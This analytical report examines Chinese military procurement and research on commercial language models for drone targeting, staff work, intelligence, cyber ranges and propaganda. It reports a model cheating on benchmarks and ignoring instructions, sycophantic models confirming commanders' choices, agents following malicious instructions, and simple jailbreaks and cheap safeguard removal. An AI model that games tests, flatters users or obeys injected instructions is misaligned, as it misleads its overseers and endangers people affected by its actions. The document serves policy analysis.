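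The idea is reasonable if the model only assigns targets. NUDT wanted its anti-drone vehicle's radar to find small drones within 4 km and its microwave weapon to work out to at least 1.5 km, and it named the DJI Phantom 4, a consumer drone, as a typical target. At its top speed of about 20 meters a second, a Phantom 4 would take roughly two minutes to fly from 4 km away to 1.5 km away. A language model could propose which defender should take which intruder in that time, but aiming at an intruder that swerves requires much faster software.

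Researchers at Beihang were interested in such systems before DeepSeek became famous. *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers from Beihang and AVIC's aircraft manufacturer in Chengdu, proposed using a language model to reduce the workload of pilots who have to fly their own aircraft and direct drones at the same time.

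Cheung and Lau say the organizations that have advocated adopting DeepSeek include the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, another part of AVIC. They cite a 2025 paper on swarm combat by Zou Tong and three co-authors. The journal's website lists what appears to be the same paper as *基于大语言模型的集群协同决策研究*, with "cooperative" in place of "combat" in the title.

Older methods of assigning targets handle only discrete choices, such as which drone takes which target. Zou Tong and colleagues wanted a language model to make those choices together with continuous ones about the drones' positions. They tested the method in a simulator, using general-purpose models "such as GPT and DeepSeek", and compared it with optimization and machine-learning methods. They concluded that it was feasible and stressed that it accepts flexible inputs and produces results people can interpret.

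This evidence comes from a research paper and is weak support for the idea that Chengdu is committed to DeepSeek in particular, since the researchers used DeepSeek alongside its American competitor as one of several models that could fill the role. *SWARM-LLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which a language model breaks a high-level order into tasks and distributes them among the machines. It too was tested in simulation. Command software for groups of unmanned vehicles has since advanced beyond the systems in these papers.

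*Large foundation models empowering unmanned aerial vehicle intelligence*, a later review by Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), shows that most of this research is far from an armed drone. It compares eight systems that use large models to navigate, search, deliver packages or coordinate swarms. Six call a language model, or one that also handles images, over the internet. One runs its models on a local server, and one has no stated hardware. Researchers tested three of the eight on real aircraft and the other five only in simulation.

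The only DeepSeek model in the comparison is a 14-billion-parameter version distilled into Alibaba's Qwen. The package-delivery system uses it to extract the floor and landmarks from delivery requests, a kind of task language models do well. At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs only 7 GB of memory. Shao and colleagues, one of whom is from the Chengdu institute, name deployment on the aircraft itself as one of the field's main challenges.

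### What Chinese engineers doubt

Chinese commentators have been more enthusiastic than many of the engineers. Asia Times reported that Xu Bingjun, a military columnist at a think tank under the state news agency Xinhua, wrote in early 2025 that DeepSeek would make more autonomous drones, tanks and ships possible. Specialists raised objections in technical journals a few months later.

The PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy objects that R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms. This is correct for the full model, but it applies equally to the supposedly "more compact" V3. Both have 671 billion parameters and use 37 billion of them for each token.

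V3 needs less time and computing per answer than R1 because it usually answers at once, while R1 first writes out its reasoning. But a drone without enough memory for R1 cannot run V3 either. The realistic candidates for a drone are the small distilled models, which know less and reason less reliably than V3 or R1.

The academy experts' other, more serious complaint is that V3's tactical suggestions are sometimes unstable and its target assignments too aggressive. An officer in a planning office can strike out a bad assignment, but no one can do that on a drone that has lost contact with its operator. This is a reason to keep the model in an advisory role even if engineers solve the memory problem.

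Evaluators at defense research institutes also reported that response times fluctuate and that results are hard to reproduce when the network is under strain. Engineers have to design a weapon around its slowest response, so a good average does not help much. Network problems also weaken the case for keeping the model on a server and radioing its answers to the drone instead of running it onboard. In *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems*, Zou, Chang and colleagues (2026) treat scarce computing power and poor communications as normal combat conditions for swarms of loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target.

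The same evaluators criticized tests with small samples, which can miss high error rates. A model that assigns targets correctly in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true error rate as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Testers would need about 300 trials without an error to show that the rate is below 1 percent. Those trials would also have to resemble real combat, which is harder to arrange than many simulator runs.

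Other analysts worry that outsiders could study an open model to find ways of manipulating it, or that data could leak. In response, supporters of wide deployment propose several layers of verification, watermarks to trace the model, and multifactor authentication. Those measures make tampering and unauthorized access harder, but they would not stop a model that no one has tampered with from choosing the wrong target.

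One paper in Cheung and Lau's survey puts DeepSeek at about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and concludes that it can run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but unofficial estimates are about 1.8 trillion parameters, with some 280 billion used for each token. By those estimates, the full DeepSeek model, with 671 billion parameters, is more than a third of GPT-4's size. The ratio is close to one-eighth only for the parameters used per token, which determine how much arithmetic the model does. A drone running the full model would still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

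NUDT researchers claim that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy used in training by about 40 percent compared with models of GPT-4's class. Outsiders cannot check the comparison because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's energy use. A bigger problem is that the researchers present the saving as a reason to run DeepSeek close to the battlefield. Training happens once, in a data center, and the energy it uses does not affect whether the finished model can run on a vehicle's battery.

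All these assessments concern models from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). V4 may well choose targets more sensibly than V3 did, but Chinese engineers would have to repeat their tests with larger samples to find out.

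## Command, planning and intelligence work

Command staffs spend much of their time reading reports, translating foreign material and drafting plans. Language models are much better suited to this work than to driving a vehicle, because staff work is mostly text and an officer can usually wait a minute for an answer. Five PLA requests for commercial models to help with command and office work are publicly known. They show that buyers moved from running one developer's models on an office network to wanting several developers' models for building their own software.

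### Five requests

IANS reports that in October 2024 a military buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. GLM was an ordinary choice at the time, since DeepSeek was not yet famous and Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, had already published the weights of several small models. One of them, GLM-4-9B, has about nine billion parameters and takes up about 18 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single AI chip. IANS does not say which version the buyer wanted. The buyer could have downloaded GLM-4-9B without contacting Zhipu, but a larger, closed GLM model would have required the company's cooperation.

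According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a single system with six functions, built on a DeepSeek model. Most of the functions were not new. Probasco and colleagues describe similar requests from 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek became well known.

| Function requested in August 2025 | Similar PLA request in 2023–24 | Can a text-only DeepSeek model do it? |
|---|---|---|
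| Translation | Translating Ukrainian and English documents | Yes |
| Extracting key information | Extracting text from audio and video for analysis | Yes, once other software has produced the text |
| Answering questions | None described | Yes, if it can search the unit's documents |
| Drafting documents | Automatic weekly and monthly reports | Yes |
| Flight-path analysis | Finding normal patterns in ship traffic | No, it needs tracking software |
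| Image comparison | Detecting changes in images over time | No, it needs an image model |

DeepSeek's main models at the time handled only text, so a contractor would have needed other software for the last two functions. For example, tracking software might detect that an aircraft has circled the same stretch of coast three times, and DeepSeek could then put that in a report. In a more ambitious proposal described in Cheung and Lau's survey, researchers at NUDT, the military's technology university, want DeepSeek to combine radar, satellite and drone data into a live picture of electromagnetic activity. This would also require other programs to turn the signals into text or tables first.

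McFaul and Bresnick also describe a request for a DeepSeek-enabled command system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. They don't date the request, but it predates their article of April 20, 2026. The model would probably break one order into tasks for many machines, as language models do in research on drone swarms. The PLA had already looked for other parts of such a system. Probasco and colleagues found one request for software that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Nobody can type separate instructions to 80 aircraft in a fast-moving situation, so a model that turns one sentence into 80 assignments would be useful, provided other software checks them.

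IANS reports that in January 2026 the military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system". The servers had to support development work with both Qwen and DeepSeek, which suggests that the engineers had not settled on a model.

Two months later, researchers at NUDT published a paper on an AI agent that gives battalion-level advice. CW Pakistan (2026), a technology news site, reports that the PLA has deployed the agent and that the researchers, led by Bo Huang, suggest it may be the world's first autonomous command tool integrated into frontline operations. The researchers say they have already embedded it in a command information platform that can support a battalion. These are the developers' claims, and such a platform could also be in a laboratory or training center. The site does not identify the language model behind the agent, and there is no known link to the January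 servers.

The last of the five requests dates from May, but IANS does not give the year. It must be 2025 or 2026, since the oldest record that IANS mentions is from October 2024 and the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) came out on November 20, 2026. The later year is much more likely, because IANS mentions the request right after the one from January 2026 and because the military wanted to run Moonshot AI's Kimi models without internet access. Moonshot did not publish the weights of a flagship Kimi model until July 2025. In May 2025, a buyer could have downloaded only smaller Kimi models, which would have been a strange choice for the work described.

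That work was to develop software and AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. To fix a bug, for instance, it reads the code, changes it, runs a test and uses the result to decide what to try next. Coding agents normally look things up online and download ready-made components. On an isolated network, staff have to copy those components in beforehand and keep them up to date.

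The military also wanted all four model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax) to work there, which could take a lot of hardware. Kimi K2, the Kimi flagship from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, the parameters alone would nearly fill the memory of two eight-chip Ascend servers. Supporting all four families would let the unit compare the models on its own tasks and switch to another if one developer fell behind or stopped publishing weights.

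The May document was a request for comments, in which a buyer typically asks suppliers to comment on its draft requirements before inviting bids, so it is weaker evidence of a purchase than an ordinary tender. McFaul and Bresnick overstate their evidence when they write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models. That evidence consists of requests, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the article that it does not support comprehensive claims about adoption.

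### From a question to a draft

A staff system that answers questions about a unit's own documents usually relies on retrieval. The language model's training data doesn't include last week's reports, so other software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

The software first splits the unit's documents into passages of a few hundred words. A small model converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,024 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores these vectors in an index. At two bytes per number, the vectors for a million passages take up about 2 GB, so this part of the system needs little hardware.

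Suppose an officer asks how many ships took part in a foreign navy's exercise last month. The software converts the question into a vector *q* and compares it with the vector *p* of every passage, typically by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

A result close to 1 means the question and the passage are probably about the same thing. The software puts the five or ten best matches into a prompt with the question and instructions such as "answer only from these passages and cite them". The language model drafts an answer. The officer checks the number of ships against the cited passages, then corrects, approves or discards the draft.

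*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the American security company Recorded Future, describes a patent held by the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, which belongs to Norinco. The academy applied for the patent in October 2024 and received it in May 2025. The inventors propose a system that updates an "intelligence vector dataset" in real time and uses it to help build prompts. Each prompt template has five parts: the role the model should play, the instruction, the context, the input data and the desired type of output.

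The inventors also want to fine-tune the model, a version of Zhipu's ChatGLM, on examples that military specialists have checked. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and can teach it military vocabulary and report formats. It is too slow for daily news, while a new report can go into the index within minutes.

According to Haver's summary, an August 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, compared large models to encyclopedias and argued that they cannot replace current intelligence because they can only draw on their training data. Retrieval partly answers this objection because it lets a model also draw on current intelligence that somebody has collected and indexed.

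The search can miss the passage that matters, for example when a report identifies a ship by its hull number and the officer types its name. The model may then write a fluent answer from the other passages, with no sign that anything is missing. Checking the citations will not reveal the omission, because they may all be accurate. The index also has to enforce security clearances, or a clerk could learn from a summary what he is not allowed to read in the original.

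### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a reprint of the Reuters investigation, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that the same work would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Some English-language reports confuse the university with Xi'an University of Technology.

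"Assessed" is probably a loose paraphrase, because reports from the time of the announcement describe a system that generates scenarios. GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough* (2025), which cites the university's website, reports that Professor Fu Yanfang's team had automated the generation of scenarios for military simulations. The headline of Global Times' *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025) also describes the system this way. Assessing a scenario would be a much bigger job than generating one, because the system would have to play the battle out and judge the result, rather than only write down which forces are where, under what conditions, and what might happen.

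It is also unclear whether the 48 hours given for human planners covers all 10,000 scenarios or only one. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, relaying Global Times, writes that a person would need at least that long for "the same job", meaning all 10,000. That would leave about 17 seconds for each scenario, barely enough to write one sentence. GMT8 Press's wording could also mean that a commander needs 48 hours for a single scenario. The claimed speed-up is 3,600-fold if the 48 hours covers all 10,000 scenarios and 36 million-fold if it covers one.

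Generating 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds works out at 4.8 milliseconds per scenario. A language model that writes 20 tokens a second needs 50 milliseconds for a single token, so it cannot have written the scenarios one after another, but it could have written many at the same time. Even at 200 tokens per scenario, about a paragraph, this would require some 42,000 tokens a second, or more than 2,000 simultaneous streams at 20 tokens a second each. A cluster of AI chips could do this, but the same number of scenarios can be reached with much less computing power.

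The system works from a knowledge graph of the battlefield, according to dev.ua. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as which unit has which missile and how far that missile flies. A language model is well suited to building one because it can read manuals and records of past exercises, extract facts and suggest rules about which events can follow from which. This might take hours, but the team could do it in advance and not count it in the 48 seconds.

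Ordinary software can then fill in the variables. Ten types of terrain, ten kinds of weather, ten mixes of forces and ten times of attack give 10,000 combinations, which a laptop can list in less than a second. If the Xi'an system works like this, DeepSeek matters because it affects the quality of the facts and rules, which the number of scenarios does not measure. If the model misreads a missile's range, the wrong figure may appear in thousands of scenarios.

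Planners might still find such a tool useful for training exercises or for finding situations in which a plan fails. But they would need help choosing which scenarios to read, since reading 10,000 at one minute each would take about 167 hours. A more informative test would be to mix some of the system's scenarios with ones written by experienced planners and have other officers grade them without knowing which were which.

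### Intelligence work and its suppliers

Haver's study, published in June 2025, examines how the PLA might use generative AI to collect and analyze intelligence. She concludes that the PLA has "likely" bought such tools and "very likely" rapidly adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025. But among hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, she identified only three likely purchases for intelligence work and another fifteen that were plausible but too vague to confirm.

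In one of the three, from April 2025, an unnamed military or defense-industry buyer wanted a service that would gather news and social media posts, translate them, answer questions and write reports. In another, from November 2024, a buyer that was probably part of the PLA wanted a system to spot early signs of disease outbreaks online. Zhongke Wenge, a Beijing AI company, came first in the bidding. Probasco and colleagues quote what is evidently the same request, so the two studies share some source documents and their findings are not fully independent.

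In August 2024 the third buyer, a research institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation, sought tools to prepare scientific and technical documents for use with a language model. One tool had to work through an "OpenAI interface", which Haver takes to mean that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. That is possible, but many Chinese models also accept requests in OpenAI's format, which has become a common standard. The institute may have wanted software that could connect to any of them.

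By late May 2025, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defense-industry procurement records, many more than to ChatGLM or Qwen. None of these records shows the PLA using DeepSeek for intelligence. Haver cautions that one document can contain several references, so the number of documents is lower. A State Department official gave Reuters the same figure of more than 150 references in June 2025, but may have taken it from Recorded Future's research, in which case it does not independently confirm Haver's count.

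The oldest DeepSeek document that Haver found dates from February 2025, just after the release of R1. Probasco and colleagues mention requests for DeepSeek's models, although their data end in December 2024. Either a few PLA buyers noticed the company before it became famous, or the remark is based on later documents.

Haver's evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence comes from a supplier, the Chinese data company TRS. TRS says in its 2024 annual report that in April 2024 it adopted a DeepSeek model as the foundation for its own model, Tuotian. It used Tuotian to make a specialized model for open-source (publicly available) intelligence, whose customers include "multiple defense departments", NUDT and the PLA's National Defense University. In March 2025 TRS announced that it had also integrated R1 and built a model for simulating crises and wars.

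An annual report is better evidence than an advertisement, because a listed company can face legal trouble for false statements, but it does not show how often officers use the product or how much DeepSeek improved it. TRS reported a modest 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) in revenue from its whole open-source intelligence business in 2024, and said the business gained 90 defense customers that year. Even if all the revenue had come from those 90, they would have paid an average of about 280,000 yuan ($38,000) each.

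DataExa, a company in Xiamen that sells to the PLA, advertises a "military large model" called Tianji for more than 70 uses, including combat command and coordinating drone swarms. The company says Tianji can cross-check intelligence, warn of threats and recommend decisions. According to Haver, the intelligence chatbot in a November 2023 promotional video appears to run on ChatGLM. DataExa's development platform also included Meta's Llama and BLOOM, an open model from the international BigScience project. DataExa describes Tianji as "China's first military large model", but it was probably a set of adapted public models.

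Haver did not test any of these products. She warns that companies selling generative AI for intelligence work have an incentive to exaggerate its effectiveness and play down its faults. Landship, for example, promises commanders "accurate decision-making support" from analyzing "massive intelligence information" in promotional text quoted by Asia Times.

### Why commanders want advice from machines

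In requests from 2023 and 2024, PLA buyers wanted AI to do much more than translate and handle paperwork. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems that would use news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. One buyer wanted software to tabulate past events of a certain type and predict "the future direction of such events". Another wanted several large models to work together on video, images, speech, text and code.

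A language model can do much of the tabulating, but a buyer could find out whether it can predict unrest only by recording many forecasts and comparing them with what happened. Probasco and colleagues have no information on whether the PLA adopted any of the requested systems or how well they performed.

Many buyers also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have met such a requirement in 2024, but an older contractor could bid and install DeepSeek's weights. The requests for DeepSeek therefore do not show that the rule had exceptions, although Probasco and colleagues cite them as evidence that it did.

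Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA's leaders lack trust in their officers' judgment and may see decision-support systems as a way to compensate. But the last safeguard in using these systems is an officer who notices when the model has missed a report or invented a fact, and an officer with poor judgment is less likely to notice. Software could help such an officer by reminding him of options he has overlooked, but it cannot replace him in checking its output.

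### The PLA's own doubts

Chinese military researchers identified many of these problems early. Haver cites a November 2023 article from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, which lists a shortage of suitable training data and the difficulty of training models on state secrets. The article also warns that rivals might use generative AI to produce fake technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. Retrieval doesn't prevent this, because the system indexes a convincing forgery like any other document.

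In February 2024, researchers from the same academy warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic consequences in command and control. Four months later, another team with members from the academy wrote that current models invented facts too often to be used directly in open-source intelligence. But the team had adapted a Llama model for this work and argued that specialized models could help commanders.

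Haver also warns that developers who want military contracts have reason to make their models conform to Communist Party ideology, and that a model trained on biased analysis will probably repeat the bias. She worries that this could reinforce a reported tendency in Chinese intelligence services to assume the worst about foreign governments.

An article in *PLA Daily* on June 9, 2026, warned about sycophancy, AI models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the article called this a "severe threat" as the military came to rely more on automated systems. It warned that models could confirm commanders' existing choices and ignore alternatives, making miscalculations, losses and collateral damage more likely. The article also described generative AI as rapidly entering command, intelligence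 assessment and wargaming. The newspaper evidently considered sycophancy a practical problem, though an opinion published there is not necessarily PLA policy.

According to the article, training methods and human feedback make models inclined to agree with users. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree, sometimes even when the user is wrong.

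The bias starts with the human, so Beijing's usual reassurance that AI should not replace humans in battlefield decisions does not solve this problem. Retrieval can make it worse. If a commander asks for evidence that the enemy will land in the north, the search favors passages about a northern landing, and the model writes its answer from those. A staff officer could reduce the effect by asking the same question about the south, which would return different passages.

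## Cyber training and influence operations

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province, in eastern China, published a notice for a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". The system is a cyber range, a closed network of practice machines where people learn to break into computers and defend them. McFaul and Bresnick quote a requirement that the range "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The notice is the clearest public sign that the PLA wants commercial language models for hacking as well as paperwork.

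"Penetration" probably refers to penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with permission to find its weak points. On a range, a model could play the attacker, giving trainees an opponent at any hour, or it could coach trainees who are learning to attack. Banks and universities run ranges for similar reasons. The project's title suggests that the unit mainly wanted to train people. But software that can break into practice machines may need little change to work on real ones, so the stated purpose is weak evidence of later use.

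### One range or two

The House committees cite a July 10 notice in which the military specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, using the same two phrases as the Anhui project. The notice could be for a later stage of that project, since one purchase often produces several notices and two unrelated buyers are unlikely to have chosen the same model and phrases by chance.

The buyers could have copied their requirements from the same supplier's brochure, though, as buyers sometimes do. A contractor selling a DeepSeek-equipped cyber range would have shown it to more than one unit. IANS gives neither the location nor the title of the July project, and the year is uncertain. If the notice dates from July 2025, four months after the first, it is most likely a reissue. If it dates from July 2026, a second phase or a different buyer becomes more plausible.

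It is unclear whether the two notices belong to the same project. Until the July project's title or location is known, it is safer to count one confirmed project and a possible second. Neither McFaul and Bresnick nor IANS mentions an award, so there is no public evidence that anyone built the range.

The DeepSeek models available in March 2025 were weak at hacking by current standards, so the words "and other large models" may matter more than the name DeepSeek. With a cyber range built to accept several models, the unit could later switch to a stronger one just by replacing the model's files and adjusting some settings.

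### "Psychological attack"

McFaul and Bresnick also describe a request for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. They give no date, unit or list of functions, so this is weaker evidence than the Anhui notice. They link the request to the PLA's interest in what Chinese strategists call the cognitive domain, where the aim is to manipulate an adversary's decisions. Earlier research found that the PLA wanted AI for this purpose, including to make high-quality deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people).

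DeepSeek's text-only models could write the script for a deepfake but not generate the deepfake itself. They could also write social media posts in several languages, or separate versions of one message for soldiers, their families and local officials.

A better model would probably help influence operations less than hacking. Models from 2024 could already write fluent posts. A propaganda unit also needs accounts that platforms don't delete and readers who believe its posts, which a better model doesn't provide.

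Chinese models' political training might hinder influence operations. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that Chinese models conform more closely to the Communist Party's ideology with each new version. A propagandist posing as a Taiwanese voter needs a model that can complain about Beijing convincingly. A unit with its own copy of the weights could retrain the model to do that, but it would have to do the work itself.

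### Why hacking needs a better model

An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. A serious intrusion usually requires several exploits in sequence, with other work in between, and a mistake at any point can stop it.

If an attack takes 20 steps and a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it has about a 12 percent chance of completing the whole attack. At 95 percent per step, that chance rises to 36 percent, and at 99 percent it rises to 82 percent. Improving from 90 to 99 percent per step therefore makes success almost seven times as likely, though an officer who uses the model to summarize reports might hardly notice the same improvement, because he corrects the occasional mistake himself.

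In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others, and a good agent detects a failure and tries something else. An agent can retry without consequence on a cyber range or a private copy of a program, but on a live network every failed attempt may alert the defenders, so reliability matters more in an operation than during practice.

In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the AI security firm Irregular reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, solved none of the firm's long attack scenarios. The model often surveyed the target successfully or completed an early stage of the break-in, but then failed to finish the remaining steps.

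Researchers at the American developer Anthropic made the same distinction when they restricted access to their Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were less worried about the model's skill at finding complex flaws than about its ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine those into a complete one.

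Much of this ability comes with general progress in coding and reasoning. Zhipu said the cyber skills of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, emerged during post-training, the stage after a model's main training run, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A military cyber unit can therefore benefit from work a commercial developer did to sell a better programming assistant. Not upgrading from R1 matters fairly little for a hospital that uses it to draft medical records, but it leaves a cyber unit with a much worse tool than it could download today.

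### What the newest Chinese models can do

Remler's study, published on June 12, 2026, covers seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. He concludes that Chinese systems "can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations". He also argues that the United States should judge them by what they can do, because a model that can run a cyber campaign on its own is dangerous even if an American model is better.

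That is right about the danger, but the size of the American lead also matters. Defenders with a stronger model can find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A longer lead gives defenders more time to install the fixes.

Two new Zhipu models soon made Remler's conclusion an understatement. The company released GLM-5.2 four days after his study came out and announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

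The House committees rely on two September evaluations of GLM-5.3. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes one to an unnamed American developer, almost certainly Anthropic, which published a matching study on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. It also reports that simple techniques for getting around refusals worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time on GLM-5.3 but did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded models.

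Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in presenting free Chinese models as dangerous. Cole McFaul, who co-wrote the study, is apparently the same researcher who co-wrote the CSET work on PLA procurement, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

The other evaluation came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It had tested several earlier Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's cyber abilities as equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2.

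Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, as described in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The table compares the main results, including Zhipu's own.

| Model | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Irregular | Long attack scenarios | Solved none |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI | ExploitBench (building exploits) | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu, in eWeek | ExploitBench | 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
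| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu, in eWeek | CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, in AsiaOne | 13 multi-stage attack scenarios | Completed 3 at least once |

According to Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 matches the best American models at finding flaws but is well behind at exploiting them. ExploitBench percentages need careful interpretation because CAISI's breakdown tracks milestones toward a full exploit, and a model can reach the early ones without completing the exploit.

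The three completed scenarios are Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but counting a scenario as completed if the model succeeds at least once is a generous standard. A model with a one-in-ten chance of finishing a scenario would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65 percent of the time. The standard is fair for an attacker who can practice in private, but not for one who gets a single try.

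Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large jump between versions, reporting on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model got some answers by cheating, so some of its benchmark scores may overstate its skill. A cyber range would contain an agent that ignores its limits, but in a real operation it could attack the wrong system or expose the intruders.

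Remler cites a September 2025 CAISI finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. An agent inside an opponent's network reads files that the opponent controls, so this weakness could let the opponent mislead it.

### How far behind

The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry finds almost exactly that gap for GLM-5.3 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

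The committee and Barry measure different things. The committee counts about five months from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the finding that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits. Barry uses an index that combines scores from many cyber benchmarks to find when the best closed models were at GLM-5.3's level. Counting back from August 2026 puts that date in January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Most likely, GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less reliably.

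The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar split with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. On short, narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On AISI's cyber ranges, which test the long sequences of steps that an intrusion requires, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI put the model's lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

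The evaluators tested models that a PLA unit could download, not military systems. A unit would face only small obstacles to using GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model has 320 billion parameters and an MIT license, which allows nearly any use. At 8 bits per parameter it takes up 320 GB, so it fits on a single eight-chip Ascend server. The safeguards would not stop the unit either, since the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

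### No known live operation

The procurement records show no live military operation that used DeepSeek. The House committees found none either, but they reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters. McFaul and Bresnick say their data give only a limited view of the PLA's offensive cyber capabilities.

In late September and early October 2026, intruders breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source penetration testing tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. Anyone could have downloaded the tool and the model, so their use alone does not indicate that the PLA was involved.

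Remler goes further, writing that Chinese AI systems "are powering cyber campaigns against U.S. infrastructure". He cites a government evaluation of DeepSeek, which is a laboratory test, and a December 2025 press release from senators about "Chinese AI-enabled hackers". Chinese hackers do not necessarily use Chinese AI. Three weeks before the press release, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, an American model, to attack about thirty organizations.

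Anthropic caught that group because it can monitor the servers Claude runs on, and it closed the group's accounts. Hackers who run DeepSeek or GLM on their own machines use a somewhat weaker model, but no developer can monitor them or cut off their access. If the PLA has used such a model in an operation, purchasing records are unlikely to show it.

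## Whether DeepSeek and Zhipu themselves work with the military

Purchasing records show that Chinese military units want models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, but they don't show that these companies work with the military, because a unit can run a public model without the developer's help or knowledge. For example, one PLA hospital's DeepSeek model is probably built on Meta's Llama, but that doesn't mean Meta works with the Chinese military. US officials have accused all three Chinese companies of supporting the military themselves, but have published little evidence for this.

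### The accusation against DeepSeek

In June 2025 an anonymous senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support" to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said this support went beyond open access to the company's models and included technology services for PLA research institutions. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reprints the Reuters story.

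If the official is right, DeepSeek knew it was serving military customers. But "technology services" could mean anything from DeepSeek's engineers working inside a military laboratory to a laboratory opening an ordinary paid account, which DeepSeek offers to the public. In the Reuters story, the official does not name an institution, a contract or a date.

The official's most concrete evidence was the count of more than 150 procurement references. Reuters could not verify the count, which at most shows demand for DeepSeek's models. An award notice naming DeepSeek as the supplier would be better evidence of the company's conduct, but the official did not cite one.

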